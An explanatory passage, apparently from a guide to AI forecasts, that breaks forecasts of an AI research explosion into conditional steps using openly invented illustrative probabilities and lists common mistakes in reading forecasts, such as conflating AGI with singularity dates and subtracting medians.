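A better calculation starts with AI taking over AI research, keeps one deadline throughout, and uses the chance of each step given the steps before it. Erdil and Kokotajlo have published overall figures but none for each step, so the step figures in this table are invented. Those in the first two columns were chosen to match their totals and Erdil's account of where they differ. The last column shows the view of another kind of skeptic, who thinks AI will lack the judgment to run research but otherwise agrees with the believer.

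| By the end of 2029 | Believer | Doubts feedback | Doubts automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research | 85% | 60% | 22% |
| If so, AI progress becomes much faster | 80% | 35% | 80% |
| If so, this lasts until superintelligence | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| All three | 58% | 15% | 15% |

The answer on feedback makes the most difference. If the person who doubts feedback adopted only the believer's answer on that step, their total would rise from 15% to 34%. Adopting only the believer's answer on automation would raise it to 21%, and adopting only the answer on how long the acceleration lasts would raise it to 18%. The believer's total is 3.9 times the doubter's, and feedback alone contributes a factor of 2.3.

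Extending the deadline to 2039 removes most of the disagreement about dates but not the disagreement about feedback. Erdil's median for automating all work is 2040, so someone with his views should think it likely that AI research, just one of those jobs, will be automated by 2039. If this skeptic's probability for that step rises to 85% and the believer's to 98%, their overall probabilities become 21% and 67%. Adopting the believer's answer on automation would then raise the skeptic's overall probability only to 24%, while adopting the believer's answer on feedback would raise it to 48%.

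The two skeptics both arrive at 15%, but for different reasons, so different evidence should change their minds. Proof that AI can choose good research directions should sway the one who doubts automation but hardly affect the other. The one who doubts feedback would need to see a lab's progress keep getting faster while its supply of chips grew no faster than before. A forecast of 15% is therefore of little use until the forecaster says which step they doubt.

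These totals exclude superintelligence that arrives through steady work without an explosion, so they don't give the overall chance of superintelligence.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

The most common mistake is to quote a date for AGI as a date for the singularity. It usually appears in a sentence that names two events but gives only one year, like the headline about Hassabis's talk. Checking the original remark to see which event the speaker meant is normally enough to resolve it. Forecasts of superintelligence need the same check, since Patel and Christiano use the word for different levels of ability.

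Writing "Experts expect AGI by 2050" without the range of answers or the share of dissenters presents a median as agreement. Half of the respondents gave that year or a later one. The answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey varied too widely for any single year to represent them.

Medians also mislead when someone subtracts one from another to find how long a step will take. In an August 2026 interview with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the full automation of AI research at about 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job at about 2033. Subtracting gives two or three years. But Greenblatt expects the second to follow the first within about a year, and noted that the difference between his medians is larger than his median difference. Three equally likely scenarios show how that can happen:

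| | AI research automated | AI beats everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Middle | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years |
| Slow | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| Median | 2031 | 2033 | 1 year |

If the words "if so" are missing between the steps of a forecast, that is a sign that their probabilities were multiplied as if they were independent. A long list of steps is another warning sign. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, so a skeptic can make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. A believer can make the opposite error by telling a detailed story in which every step sounds likely, without multiplying the probabilities.

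Forecasters aren't independent either. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all published much earlier dates within a week in November 2026, after the same METR report, so their forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, thinks many of these updates were responses to evidence that people should have acted on months before.

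Reading a model's asymptote as a prediction is the easiest mistake to recognize, because the date is usually absurdly exact and the curve turns vertical just before it. In the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites against the singularity, the population became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.
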